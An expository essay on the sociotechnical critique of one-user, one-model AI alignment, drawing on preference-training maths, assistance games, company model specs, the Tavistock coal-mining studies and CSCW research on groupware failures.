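# The sociotechnical critique of one-user, one-model AI alignment

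## Alignment, and the study of how people work together with computers

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values. In much of this research, one person gives instructions to one model, and the question is whether the model does what that person wants. The sociotechnical critique, made by researchers who study how groups and organizations use computers, is that this setup leaves out much of what makes an assistant's work good or bad.

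A manager asks an AI assistant to turn her notes into a project's weekly status report. The assistant produces two tidy pages. The manager, who is the only person who can rate the assistant, reads them, is pleased, and sends them to six colleagues. One colleague has to work out which of two database migrations a sentence refers to. Another sees that the report lists a task as finished when it is still waiting for review, and writes to everyone to correct it. The rest read two pages to find the few lines that concern them. If the assistant saved the manager forty minutes but each colleague lost fifteen, the team lost fifty minutes overall.

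The false line about the unfinished task was an ordinary error. The manager did not want it and would have deleted it had she noticed, so an assistant that served her better would have avoided it. The length and the vague sentence are harder to judge. Two full pages suited her, and she knew which migration she meant, so she saw nothing wrong with either. Whether the assistant was aligned in these respects depends on whether her judgment is the one that counts.

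### Alignment, principals and dyads

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, describe the goal of alignment as ensuring that an AI produces intended outcomes without undesirable side effects. This description leaves open who intends the outcomes and who finds the side effects undesirable. They note that one can answer from the standpoint of the people who build a system, the people who use it, or society at large. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who listed several things an AI might align with: a person's literal instructions, the intention behind those instructions, the preferences the person's choices reveal, the preferences the person would have under better conditions, the person's interests, or the person's values. Alignment, then, means making an AI system act as intended or valued, and the dispute is over whose intentions and values count.

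Terry and colleagues focus on the end-user, a person dealing directly with an AI to get a specific thing done. They separate three objectives. Specification alignment is agreement on what the AI should produce, process alignment is agreement on how it should produce it, and evaluation alignment means that the user can check and understand the result. The manager's case does fairly well on all three. She and the assistant agreed on a status report, she had no objection to how it worked from her notes, and she read the result before sending it. Better support for evaluation might have helped her catch the false line. This analysis leaves out the six colleagues, a limit that Terry and colleagues openly acknowledge. They set out to analyze a basic cycle of input, execution and output, which is reasonable and does not imply that nobody else matters.

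A principal is a person or organization whose instructions or objectives an AI system should act on. The manager is one, and her employer may be another if it supplies the assistant and sets rules for its use. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu et al. (2026) distinguish principals from non-users, people who do not operate an assistant but are affected by it. The assistant may receive information about non-users in its context, pick up their voices through a microphone, or reach them through its outputs and actions. The six colleagues are affected in this last way.

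Chen and colleagues observe that designers of conversational systems have historically modeled interaction as a dyad, or pair, of one user and one system, and current chat software largely keeps that structure, typically filing all human input under a single "user" role however many people are typing. They use the term "single-user assumption" for the way assistants organize information and authority around one primary user. While that term describes how products work, the dyadic framing of alignment is a way of judging them. Under this framing, alignment is a relation between one human and one model, and it succeeds or fails within their exchange. The assumption and the framing tend to go together, but a company could build an assistant for one user and still judge it by how it affects everyone who receives its output.

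The dyad also appears in how developers train assistants. In preference training, people known as raters read a request and two or more possible responses, and choose the better response. A second model learns to predict these judgments and score responses, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce responses that score higher. Where raters disagree, this kind of training commonly reduces their feedback to one aggregated objective, as Chen and colleagues point out, and does not represent several people with different aims and different authority. A rater comparing two drafts of the status report would be in roughly the manager's position, able to see the request and the text but not the six readers. A developer could tell raters to imagine those readers, but that would not give the raters any information from the readers themselves.

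### Computer-supported cooperative work

Computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW, is the field with the longest record of studying people like the six colleagues. It examines how groups and organizations work with and through computers. The field took shape in the 1980s, when Irene Greif and Paul Cashman coined its name. It grew partly out of disappointment with office automation, whose designers had paid too little attention to how people in offices behave toward one another. It brought computer scientists together with sociologists, anthropologists and psychologists, and some of its early case studies examined systems that served one user but left the group worse off.

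Articulation work is the coordinating, adjusting and repairing that makes separate people's tasks fit together. The sociologist Anselm Strauss introduced the concept, and CSCW researchers took it up in the early 1990s. The colleague who writes to the others to say that the task is still in review is doing articulation work. It is in nobody's job description, and an observer who watched only the manager and her assistant would miss it.

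### The coal mines behind the word "sociotechnical"

The term "sociotechnical" is older than CSCW and comes from British coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner who held a fellowship there, published a study of what happened to miners when machinery changed how they dug coal. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, the older "hand-got" method had small teams working close together on short faces (exposed walls of coal) and doing every part of the job. The mechanized "longwall" method spread the men along one very long face and divided them into shifts, so that no person or team could see the whole task.

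Trist and Bamforth found that the new method, though more efficient in theory, had broken up the groups on which the work depended. Morale suffered, and the men fought among themselves, blamed one another and resisted the new arrangements. Managers could no longer observe the whole operation, so the mines added layers of supervision. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that when the fieldwork began in 1949, the industry's productivity had not risen in step with mechanization, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absenteeism averaged 20 percent among those who stayed.

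The fieldwork began after Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, mining with modern equipment but without the usual troubles. Better control of the roof had made shorter faces possible. The area's general manager had devised the technical scheme, and the men, with union support, had proposed how to staff it. They worked in largely self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts, much as miners had done before mechanization. By Trist's account, absence was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. He gives no figures for the seam, and he was writing three decades later as the leading advocate of the approach. The case persuaded him that people using a given technology can be organized in more than one way. Calling a workplace sociotechnical means treating the technology and how people organize their work around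 it as one system, whose results depend on how well the two fit.

Mumford (2006) traces the sociotechnical approach to the Tavistock group's decision that its projects should both add to knowledge and improve work that was unsatisfactory in human terms. Critics of one-user alignment who use the term often adopt the second aim too. A reader may accept their account of how work gets done without sharing all their views on how it should be done.

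The Tavistock researchers later published figures, in a 1963 follow-up study. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall panels in the same seam, at neighboring pits, with the same cutting technology. Both panels worked a daily cycle of three shifts. Men undercut the coal and broke it loose with explosives, fillers shoveled it onto a conveyor and propped up the roof, and pullers moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. The conventional panel had 14 groups, each with one main task and separate pay, while the whole team on the "composite" panel shared every task and one pay packet.

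| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output, as a share of the panel's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Only 7 points of the 32 percent came from unavoidable causes. The other 25 points, a quarter of all the time the men spent at the face, were extra work that one group made for another. The cuttermen's pay depended on yards cut, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers focused on tons filled and set roof supports without much thought for the pullers. The pullers left old supports lying in the track where the cuttermen would come through next. Each group could do well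 by its own measure while the cycle fell behind. Nobody objected much, because management paid for the extra work. Trist and colleagues called this pattern "the institution of made work."

The comparison covers only one pair of panels, which the researchers chose as the most extreme cases they had met. The two differed in pay as well as in organization, so the figures cannot separate the effect of working as a group from the effect of being paid as one. The conventional panel also had a worse haulage system, and the 67 percent figure does not account for that, though the researchers attributed part of the haulage trouble to the same disorganization, since lagging faces kept drawing maintenance workers away. The table is therefore poor evidence for how much group working adds, but much better evidence that a group's measured success at its own task can come partly from pushing work onto the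 next shift.

Roughly the same thing happened with the status report. Like the cuttermen's, the manager's measure of success covers only her own task. The parallel is limited, because longwall mining reorganized whole jobs, while her assistant changed one document. The miners' extra work also showed up in wages and in observers' records of time at the coal face, but probably no one will ever record the fifteen minutes that each colleague lost.

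### Three claims

Stripped of its examples, the critique comes to three claims:

1. A group often settles what counts as good work.
2. An exchange with one person does not reveal what the group has settled.
3. Harms and benefits of the exchange fall on people outside it.

The status report described the work as "finished." If the manager's notes used that word loosely, but her team reserves it for work that has passed review, the line was true as she meant it and false as her colleagues read it. Which reading is right depends on a convention that the team built up over time, and the manager and the assistant cannot change that convention by agreeing with each other.

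A defender of the dyadic framing can accept all of this. The manager presumably wants a report her team can use, so her own intentions, properly understood, already include the team's standards, and an assistant that served her well would respect them. On this view, the group's standard is one more thing to learn about the user. This reply works when the user knows the standard and either thinks to mention it or is asked. A user can tell the assistant that six people will read the report and that "finished" means reviewed, so it is false that an exchange can never reveal the group's standard. It is more plausible that people often leave such things out because they take them for granted, and sometimes because they don't know them. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer will probably change as assistants gain access to past documents and longer memories.

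The claim about harms and benefits is interesting when the effects on other people are large and nobody in the exchange has reason to notice them. Some are downstream effects, which fall on people who later receive, check or live with what an exchange produced, as the six colleagues do. Others are collective effects, which come from many exchanges together and cannot be seen in any one of them. If every manager in the company sent out two smooth pages a week, people might stop reading status reports, though no single report would have caused this. Benefits can go unnoticed too. The manager would give the assistant no more credit for a report that saved six readers ten minutes each than for one that merely pleased her.

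No single founding text combines these claims, which are spread across the sociotechnical tradition, CSCW and several branches of AI research. Even within research on assistants built on large language models, Chen and colleagues found the relevant work scattered across human-computer interaction, language processing, machine learning, security, robotics and research on AI agents. They searched five databases for studies from 2022 onward, using dozens of alternative terms, and narrowed more than 4,000 records to 58 studies. Work from such different fields does not all support the same conclusion. For example, a security study showing that a shared assistant exposes one person's stored data to another is good evidence of harm outside the exchange between user and model, but it does not address who decides what counts as good work.

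## What the one-user, one-model framing assumes

The dyadic framing combines three assumptions:

- One source of instructions: a single person tells the system what to do.
- One source of value: a single person's preferences settle whether the result is good.
- Evaluation within the exchange: a judge needs to see only the request and the response.

These three assumptions tend to come together, but a designer can drop any one and keep the other two. Suppose the manager lets her deputy give the assistant orders about the status report, while she alone reads the draft and decides whether it is good. The only change is that the assistant now takes instructions from two people. Or suppose only the manager gives orders, but she and her six colleagues all score the draft by comparing it with her request. Seven people's preferences now count, but all seven still judge only the exchange. Or the manager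 might give all the orders and do all the scoring, but score the report a week later, when the corrections have come in and she knows which misunderstandings it caused. She now judges what happened after the exchange, but she is still the only judge, so her colleagues' lost time lowers the score only if she hears about it and minds.

Evidence against one assumption can therefore leave the others standing.

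### One human who knows the reward

The picture of one human and one machine has an exact mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the alignment problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human values, but only the human knows what that is. The robot has to infer it from what she does. Researchers also call this kind of model an assistance game. Its parts are

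$$M = \langle S, \{A^{\mathbf{H}}, A^{\mathbf{R}}\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where the bold letters stand for the human and the robot, and:

- $S$ is the set of possible states of the world.
- $A^{\mathbf{H}}$ and $A^{\mathbf{R}}$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of things the human might value. One member of it, $\theta$, describes what she does value.
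- $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$ is the reward, a number that depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$.
- $P_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states and values of $\theta$.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and value of $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$, but the robot does not. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward.

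In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, worth $\theta$ each to the human, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot and does what is best for herself, she makes two paperclips. A robot that began with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, and that expects her to act this way, can conclude only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. She would do better to make one of each herself, which is worth 0.04 less to her than two paperclips, provided the robot takes this as a sign that she hardly cares which it makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more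 generally that acting as though the robot were absent is often not the best way to teach it.

The game has one source of value, since $\theta$ belongs to one person. It also has one source of instructions, in the loose sense that her behavior is the robot's only evidence about $\theta$. But the reward depends on the state of the world, not just on what happens within the exchange, and that state can include how six colleagues spent their afternoon. If the manager's $\theta$ gives weight to their time, the robot does best by writing her a short report.

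This counts in favor of the one-human model, but two features of the game make alignment look easier than it is. First, both players see the whole state, whereas the manager never saw her colleagues puzzling over the database migrations. Second, the human knows $\theta$ exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the robot with an employee, who has desires of his own, and argue that misalignment in AI arises entirely because the machine lacks information that its principal has. Critics reply that the principal may lack it too. If the manager does not know that her team reserves "finished" for reviewed work, the machine cannot learn that convention by watching her.

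The paper that introduced the game also considers settings with more than one human. It opens by referring to "the humans", in the plural, in a system's environment, and it suggests an extension in which the robot serves a group whose members may have competing objectives. It compares this extension to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with making rules for people who want different things.

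### How developers score a response

Assistance games are a way of thinking about alignment. When developers train actual assistants they mostly use preference training, and there the mathematics is narrower. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual version. Let $x$ be a request and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two responses to it. The method supposes that every response has a hidden score, $r^*(x, y)$, and that the scores determine how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

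$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers $y_1$, and $d$ is the gap between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If the scores are equal, the person prefers each response half the time. If one response scores one point higher, the person prefers it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 percent.

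Nobody can observe the hidden score, so the second model in preference training, written $r_\phi$, estimates it. Here $\phi$ stands for that model's adjustable parameters. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big) \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the model gives winners higher scores than losers. The developer then adjusts the assistant itself, written $\pi$, to achieve

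$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x, y) \right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \left[ \pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's responses. The second is a penalty for differing from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The developer needs the penalty because the estimated scores are reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared.

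*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov and colleagues, introduced a way to train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model, but the method pursues the same objective. In September 2026, *FestDPO*, a paper on generators that produce their output in a few steps, still presented the pairwise model and the penalized reward as the standard approach.

The score $r$ depends only on the request $x$ and the response $y$, not on who will read the response or what happens to them afterwards. The same status report in answer to the same request therefore gets the same score whether six people read it or nobody does. This is the strictest form of evaluation within the exchange. The best assistant under the formula multiplies each response's probability in the starting model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A consequence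 that does not affect $r$ therefore has no influence on which responses become more likely.

The limit is less strict than it looks, because the request $x$ can be long. It might include the list of recipients, the team's glossary and last month's complaints about the length of reports. A rater who saw all this could reward a draft that took it into account, and the score would then reflect the colleagues' needs to the extent that somebody had written them down.

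Comparisons also can't reveal a drawback that every candidate response shares equally, however much context the rater has. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for a given request, adding the same amount to every response's score changes neither the preferences nor the best assistant. If both drafts would take each colleague fifteen minutes to read, the rater's choice between them provides no information about that reading time. The rater could take it into account if a third candidate suggested that the manager send two lines instead, but someone would have to think to include that candidate.

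### Raters who are not the user

Although the formula has one score, in practice the scores come from many strangers rather than one person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early assistant trained in this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, to rank between four and nine responses to each request. Most of the requests came from customers, and the contractors had only the request itself from which to guess what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this guess could differ from what the customer intended.

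The value judgments came from contractors rather than from the users who supplied the instructions. Any two contractors agreed only about 73 percent of the time, and to save money the researchers usually had a single contractor judge each comparison.

The formula treats a divided group of raters the same as an undecided one. Suppose that 73 out of 100 raters firmly prefer the short status report and the other 27 just as firmly prefer the long one. The scoring model will put the short report about one point ahead. It would do the same if all 100 raters mildly preferred the short report and each would choose it 73 times in 100. Preference training therefore combines many people's values into those of one imaginary person, whom *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as an average or aggregated user.

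### One role for everyone who types

Yang and colleagues find the same compression in chat templates, the formats software uses to pass a conversation to a model. A template divides the conversation into roles. The "system" role usually contains standing instructions from the company that deploys the assistant, the "user" role what people type, and the "assistant" role the replies. Yang and colleagues compare three designs.

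| Template | Roles in the conversation |
|---|---|
| Single-user | system; user; assistant |
| Multi-user, serialized | system; one user role that holds everyone's words, with a name before each person's part; assistant |
| Multi-user, native | system; user A; user B; assistant |

None of the tested interfaces had native support for multiple users, so studying several users at once meant putting everyone's words into one user role and marking each speaker with a phrase, a colon or a tag. Some providers have added a "developer" role, which separates the company that built a product from its users but does not separate the users from each other.

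The template is weaker evidence than the formulas. A model can read names, so a serialized template does not prevent it from distinguishing the manager's words from her deputy's. Yang and colleagues' benchmark finds that models handle several users unevenly, but they did not test a native template, so their work does not show how much one would help. The table does show that the standard interface has no place to record that two people have different authority or are allowed to see different information. Someone has to write these differences into the text and hope that the model follows them.

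Yang and colleagues also write down what an assistant with several principals would have to do:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \; \big[\, w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \cdots + w_N U_N(a) \,\big]$$

The assistant chooses an action $a$, such as a reply or a decision to disclose something. $N$ is the number of users. $U_i$ measures how good the action is for user $i$, given that user's private information and level of authority, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that user counts. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions, which depends on the information the users share and on a policy that determines whose orders prevail and who may see what.

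This formula no longer assumes a single source of instructions or a single source of value, but somebody has to choose the weights. Yang and colleagues fix them in advance for their tests and leave the general question of how to combine people's preferences to later work. The sum also includes only users. If the manager's six colleagues never open the assistant, they have no $U_i$, and the formula doesn't penalize an action that wastes their time. One could add terms for them, but someone would then have to find out what people outside the conversation want.

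### The straw-man objection

An alignment researcher could accept all of this and still object that the one-user, one-model framing is a straw man, because nobody believes that only one user's wishes matter.

A good deal of evidence supports the protest. Terry and colleagues come as close as anyone to adopting the framing, but only to limit the scope of one paper. They describe AI safety and deceptive AI as critical topics, though they give them little space.

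Judging by *Scopes of Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM, the critics appear to have the wrong target. The paper sorts alignment by its audience. Dyadic alignment is for one person using one system, such as a personal assistant or an AI therapist. Small-group alignment is for a handful of people, public alignment for a community, and mass alignment for everyone. Varshney and colleagues believe that most of the literature concerns mass alignment, in which a developer gives a model one set of general values for all places and times. On this account, researchers have been designing for too many people at once, rather than too few. The paper cites only one survey for this claim, so it is an informed impression rather than a count.

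Their complaint about mass alignment nevertheless resembles the sociotechnical one. General values such as helpfulness and honesty do not include a particular company's rule that staff need a manager's approval before booking a flight. An assistant designed for everybody can miss what a team of seven has agreed on, and so can one designed for a single person. The choice of audience also doesn't determine how the result is evaluated. A developer can choose values meant for all of humanity and still check them one request and one response at a time.

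Other writers define alignment to include more than the user and the model. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe it as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of whoever operates a system, from social alignment, which also considers the other people it affects. In those terms, the status report had fairly good direct alignment and poor social alignment.

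The companies that build assistants also reject the one-user, one-model picture, at least in their published rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on its models, and users. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes an assistant as fundamentally a tool for empowering users and developers, but some of its rules exist to reduce harm. That includes harm to people other than users, since *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that OpenAI aims to keep its models from seriously harming "our users or others."

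*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, goes into more detail about who counts. It names three kinds of principal, the parties Claude takes instructions from: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should also consider the interests of people who aren't principals, such as a third party in a conversation, without taking orders from them. Under rules like these, a model would consider the six colleagues' interests but wouldn't take instructions from them. The document also ranks being helpful to operators and users below being safe and ethical when these conflict.

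Still, the framing the critics describe does appear in the work of Ouyang and colleagues. They introduce their problem by describing models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users." They put helpfulness to the user first during training and asked the contractors to prioritize truth and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. But they knew this largely user-centered system was incomplete. They write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually do what the user asks even when it could cause harm in the real world. They also name the wider population among the people affected, and do not claim that customers or contractors are the right source of preferences.

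### What survives

Commercial assistants already have to weigh instructions from at least three sources, so the objection defeats the claim that the framing assumes only one. The critics can still make a narrower claim, that these sources are ranked in tiers and the bottom tier has room for only one person. Such a ranking distinguishes a company from its customer, but it doesn't distinguish between two customers who share an assistant.

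The critique also succeeds against the assumption of a single source of value, if that means the user's preferences alone. No author discussed here defends that view, and the raters whose preferences were used to train InstructGPT were not its users. The remaining objection concerns the form of preference training, which has to end in a single score. People such as the six colleagues influence that score only through somebody else's idea of what they would want.

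The assumption that evaluation stays within the exchange is much better supported. The best evidence is that Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors early in the project to mark responses as "potentially harmful," then stopped because this took too much speculation about how people would use the text, especially since the requests came from a site where customers experimented rather than from finished products. They instead asked about things contractors could see in the text, such as sexual or violent content, insults to a protected class, or a tone unsuitable for a customer assistant. Training also stayed within the exchange, since each episode consisted of one request, one response and a score.

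Written rules about third parties do not remove this boundary. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reported for Bloomberg that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. A ranker will do better if it is instructed to consider third parties, and it should catch threats and slander. But if it is given only a request and a response, it cannot detect that six people will read "finished" as "reviewed."

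Training practice has changed since InstructGPT was published in 2022. Developers now also train agents on long tasks and use software to check the outcome, for instance by running the code an agent wrote. This extends the exchange to a whole task, but passing a test today does not show how hard the code will be for a colleague to maintain next year. Companies can also learn about harm from sources other than training scores, and OpenAI describes its rules for model behavior as one part of a larger safety strategy.

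There are sound reasons to judge within the exchange. A contractor can compare dozens of responses in the time it takes to find out what became of one report. Later events have many causes besides the response, and tracing them would mean observing people who never agreed to be observed. The method also works very well by its own measure, which is contractors' preferences. They preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers use what they can see in the exchange as a stand-in for later effects they can't see, so judging this way doesn't mean they think those effects are unimportant. The dispute is over how often the response a rater prefers is the worse one for the people who deal with it later.

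## What CSCW learned from systems that served one user at a group's expense

Designers of office software met a version of this problem in the 1980s. They built group software that appealed to the managers who commissioned it, but the rest of the group declined to use it. CSCW researchers spent much of the next two decades working out why.

### The meeting scheduler

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) begins with automatic meeting scheduling, a feature of the electronic calendars that many companies had on their networks. It looked like an obvious improvement. Someone who wanted a meeting typed in a list of names, and the program searched each person's calendar for a time that suited them all, then sent everyone a tentative appointment.

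Automatic meeting scheduling works only if everybody keeps a calendar. Grudin drew on studies by Susan Ehrlich, who had found that the people who kept one were mainly managers and executives with secretaries to maintain it. When a manager called a meeting with her staff, few of them had anything in the system, so the program treated their weeks as empty and booked them into hours when they already had other commitments. Managers' calendars were up to date, but a blank hour was seldom really free, and a manager who found it filled without permission might reject the whole system. For meetings among managers, it was wiser to ask their secretaries, as people had to do before the program existed.

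The staff could have made the feature work by keeping calendars they had no other use for, but they would have done the extra work while the person calling the meeting got the benefit. Grudin found the same split in several other products, though email was the exception. He described the problem in 1988 and again in a 1994 article on the challenges facing developers of "groupware," or software for groups.

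| Application | Who gains | Who does extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic meeting scheduling | The person who calls the meeting | Staff, who must keep calendars |
| Spoken comments on documents | The speaker, who need not type | Listeners, who cannot skim and must type in any changes |
| Project management software | The project manager | Team members, who must keep the records current |
| Database queries in plain English | Occasional users | Frequent users, who type more and lose precision |
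| Email | The person with something to say | Mostly the same person, who has to type it |

Grudin argues that companies built things their own staff would not use because managers decide what to build, and managers are good at guessing what people like themselves will want. This works well enough for a word processor, because one user's experience resembles another's. But a manager considering a meeting scheduler pictures herself calling meetings, not the engineer filling in a calendar every morning.

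Grudin thought it was sometimes reasonable to ask people to do work that benefits someone else. Programmers once resented having to document their code, he pointed out, and by 1988 most accepted it as part of the job, because the company needed software that other people could maintain. But he doubted that a company would rewrite job descriptions for a calendar feature. He also saw how hard it is to tell when the extra work is worthwhile. Suppose an application takes an hour a week from each of seven people in a group and saves one person an hour. Grudin asked whether the answer changes if that one person is the vice president of research and development, and he left the question open. Anyone who answers it has to decide how much each person's hour counts, as does anyone who sets the weights in Yang and colleagues' formula for an assistant with several users.

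Equal shares of work and benefit don't guarantee success either. Grudin's 1994 article *Groupware and Social Dynamics* takes up an argument by Lynne Markus and Terry Connolly that a shared tool can fail even when everyone would gain from it. For example, five colleagues might share a database in which adding an entry takes the writer ten minutes and saves each of the others four. If all five add one entry, each spends ten minutes and saves sixteen. But each would do better by adding nothing and reading what the others wrote, and if they all reason this way, the database stays empty.

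### Why testing one person at a time missed it

Grudin's account of evaluation bears most directly on AI alignment. He wrote that a researcher can watch a good deal of someone's spreadsheet use in an hour, whereas group activity unfolds over days or weeks and depends on rank, motives and office politics, which are hard to recreate in a laboratory. He describes a research laboratory where more than ten members took part in usability tests to refine the interface of a program for writing papers together. The laboratory produced many joint papers, and the program took only a few minutes to start. Several months later, nobody there was using it outside the experiment. Some had the wrong kind of computer, and others did not want to give up their favorite word processor.

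Preference training has a similar weakness, since a rater who compares two responses is also judging a short episode outside the setting where people will use the trained model. The two cases are only partly alike, because the co-authoring program failed when people would not use it, and people do use AI assistants.

The difficulty of evaluation also weakens Grudin's own case. If, as he maintains, it is easier to see that a group product has failed than to say why, then his explanation of the failures needs more support than he could give. He relied on published case studies, market reports and colleagues' stories, and he had no way to hold the technology constant while varying who did the work. Many of the products he discusses were also not very good, which may explain some of the failures.

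Grudin's case of plain-English database queries shows the problem. By 1985, about a thousand developers had worked on such products and companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, but none of the ventures had made a profit. Grudin blamed the split between occasional and frequent users, but he also gave technical reasons. For example, a program asked for the average secretary's salary at the United Nations might include the Secretary-General. He speculated that natural language might suit computers if neural networks gave them a more "fuzzy," human-like intelligence. Language models have since done roughly that, and many people now type plain English at computers all day. Poor technology therefore probably explains more of this failure than the split between users does.

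### Lotus Notes in a consulting firm

In *Learning from Notes*, Orlikowski (1992) watched Lotus Notes arrive in one office of a large consulting firm, which she calls Alpha. Notes combined email with shared databases and discussion forums. The firm had bought it for all its consultants and support staff, hoping that consultants would use it to share their expertise. Its chief information officer wanted to "blast Notes through our organization as quickly as possible," without pilots, and expected people to gradually find new ways of working once they had it. Orlikowski followed the office from February to June 1991, from shortly before the installation to the first months of use. She conducted 91 interviews, 59 with people in the consulting practice and 32 with technical staff, and sat in on meetings and training classes.

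The consultants took to email quickly. They had not begun to share expertise through Notes, and she gives two kinds of reason.

One problem was that employees did not know what Lotus Notes was for. Shortly before it was installed, one person called it "big email" and another asked whether it was a new version of Lotus's spreadsheet, 1-2-3. The training covered editing, mail and browsing databases, much like a course on any personal program, so people came away thinking Notes was one. One manager was pleased that his secretary could now send a memo by pushing a button instead of making twenty copies.

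The firm's incentives also discouraged the use of Notes. Alpha judged its consultants largely on billable hours, those they could charge to clients, and most consultants did not think a client would pay for time spent on Notes. Senior people with high billing rates had good reason not to learn it. The firm's competitive, individualistic culture gave people little encouragement to share what they knew. A consultant who spent an hour writing up a useful lesson for strangers in another office would have had one less billable hour, however much time she saved them.

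Orlikowski warns that she saw only the first few months in one office, and that habits might change. *Evolving with Notes*, a later study of hers, describes a customer support department that adopted the same product successfully and, over the following two years, changed how it divided up work, used its knowledge and dealt with other units. A support department and a consulting practice differ in many ways besides their incentives, so comparing the two cases cannot show that billable hours were the decisive obstacle. But because the software was the same, nobody could have predicted the two outcomes by having one person try Notes and asking whether she liked it.

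### Work that nobody writes down

In *Taking CSCW Seriously* (1992), Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon gave the field a more general way to describe what these systems overlooked. They argued that a central aim of CSCW should be to support articulation work, the work of fitting tasks together. In their view, a designer misunderstands the job if they automate the official tasks but ignore this work.

Grudin recounts how two Japanese researchers, Ishii and Ohkubo, tried to build software for office procedures using a company handbook and interviews with clerks. The clerks used so many shortcuts and modifications that the standard procedure was hard to identify. The designers took this into account, but the software still failed whenever something unforeseen happened. At a chocolate factory, a new order-processing system ran into trouble partly because the sales department had promised to let one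 customer change its Friday order until one o'clock on Monday. The computer staff regarded such favors as indiscipline, but the customer saw them as good service. Workers have long understood how much depends on this kind of improvisation. When they "work to rule," doing only what the procedures require, they can bring production to a halt.

Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss explained in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) why it is risky for designers to find all this hidden work and put it into the system. What counts as work depends on who is looking and what they record. Much of nursing, for instance, has gone unrecorded because people regarded it as part of the background. Nurses who document it can gain recognition and resources, but they can also come under closer supervision and spend more of their day on documentation.

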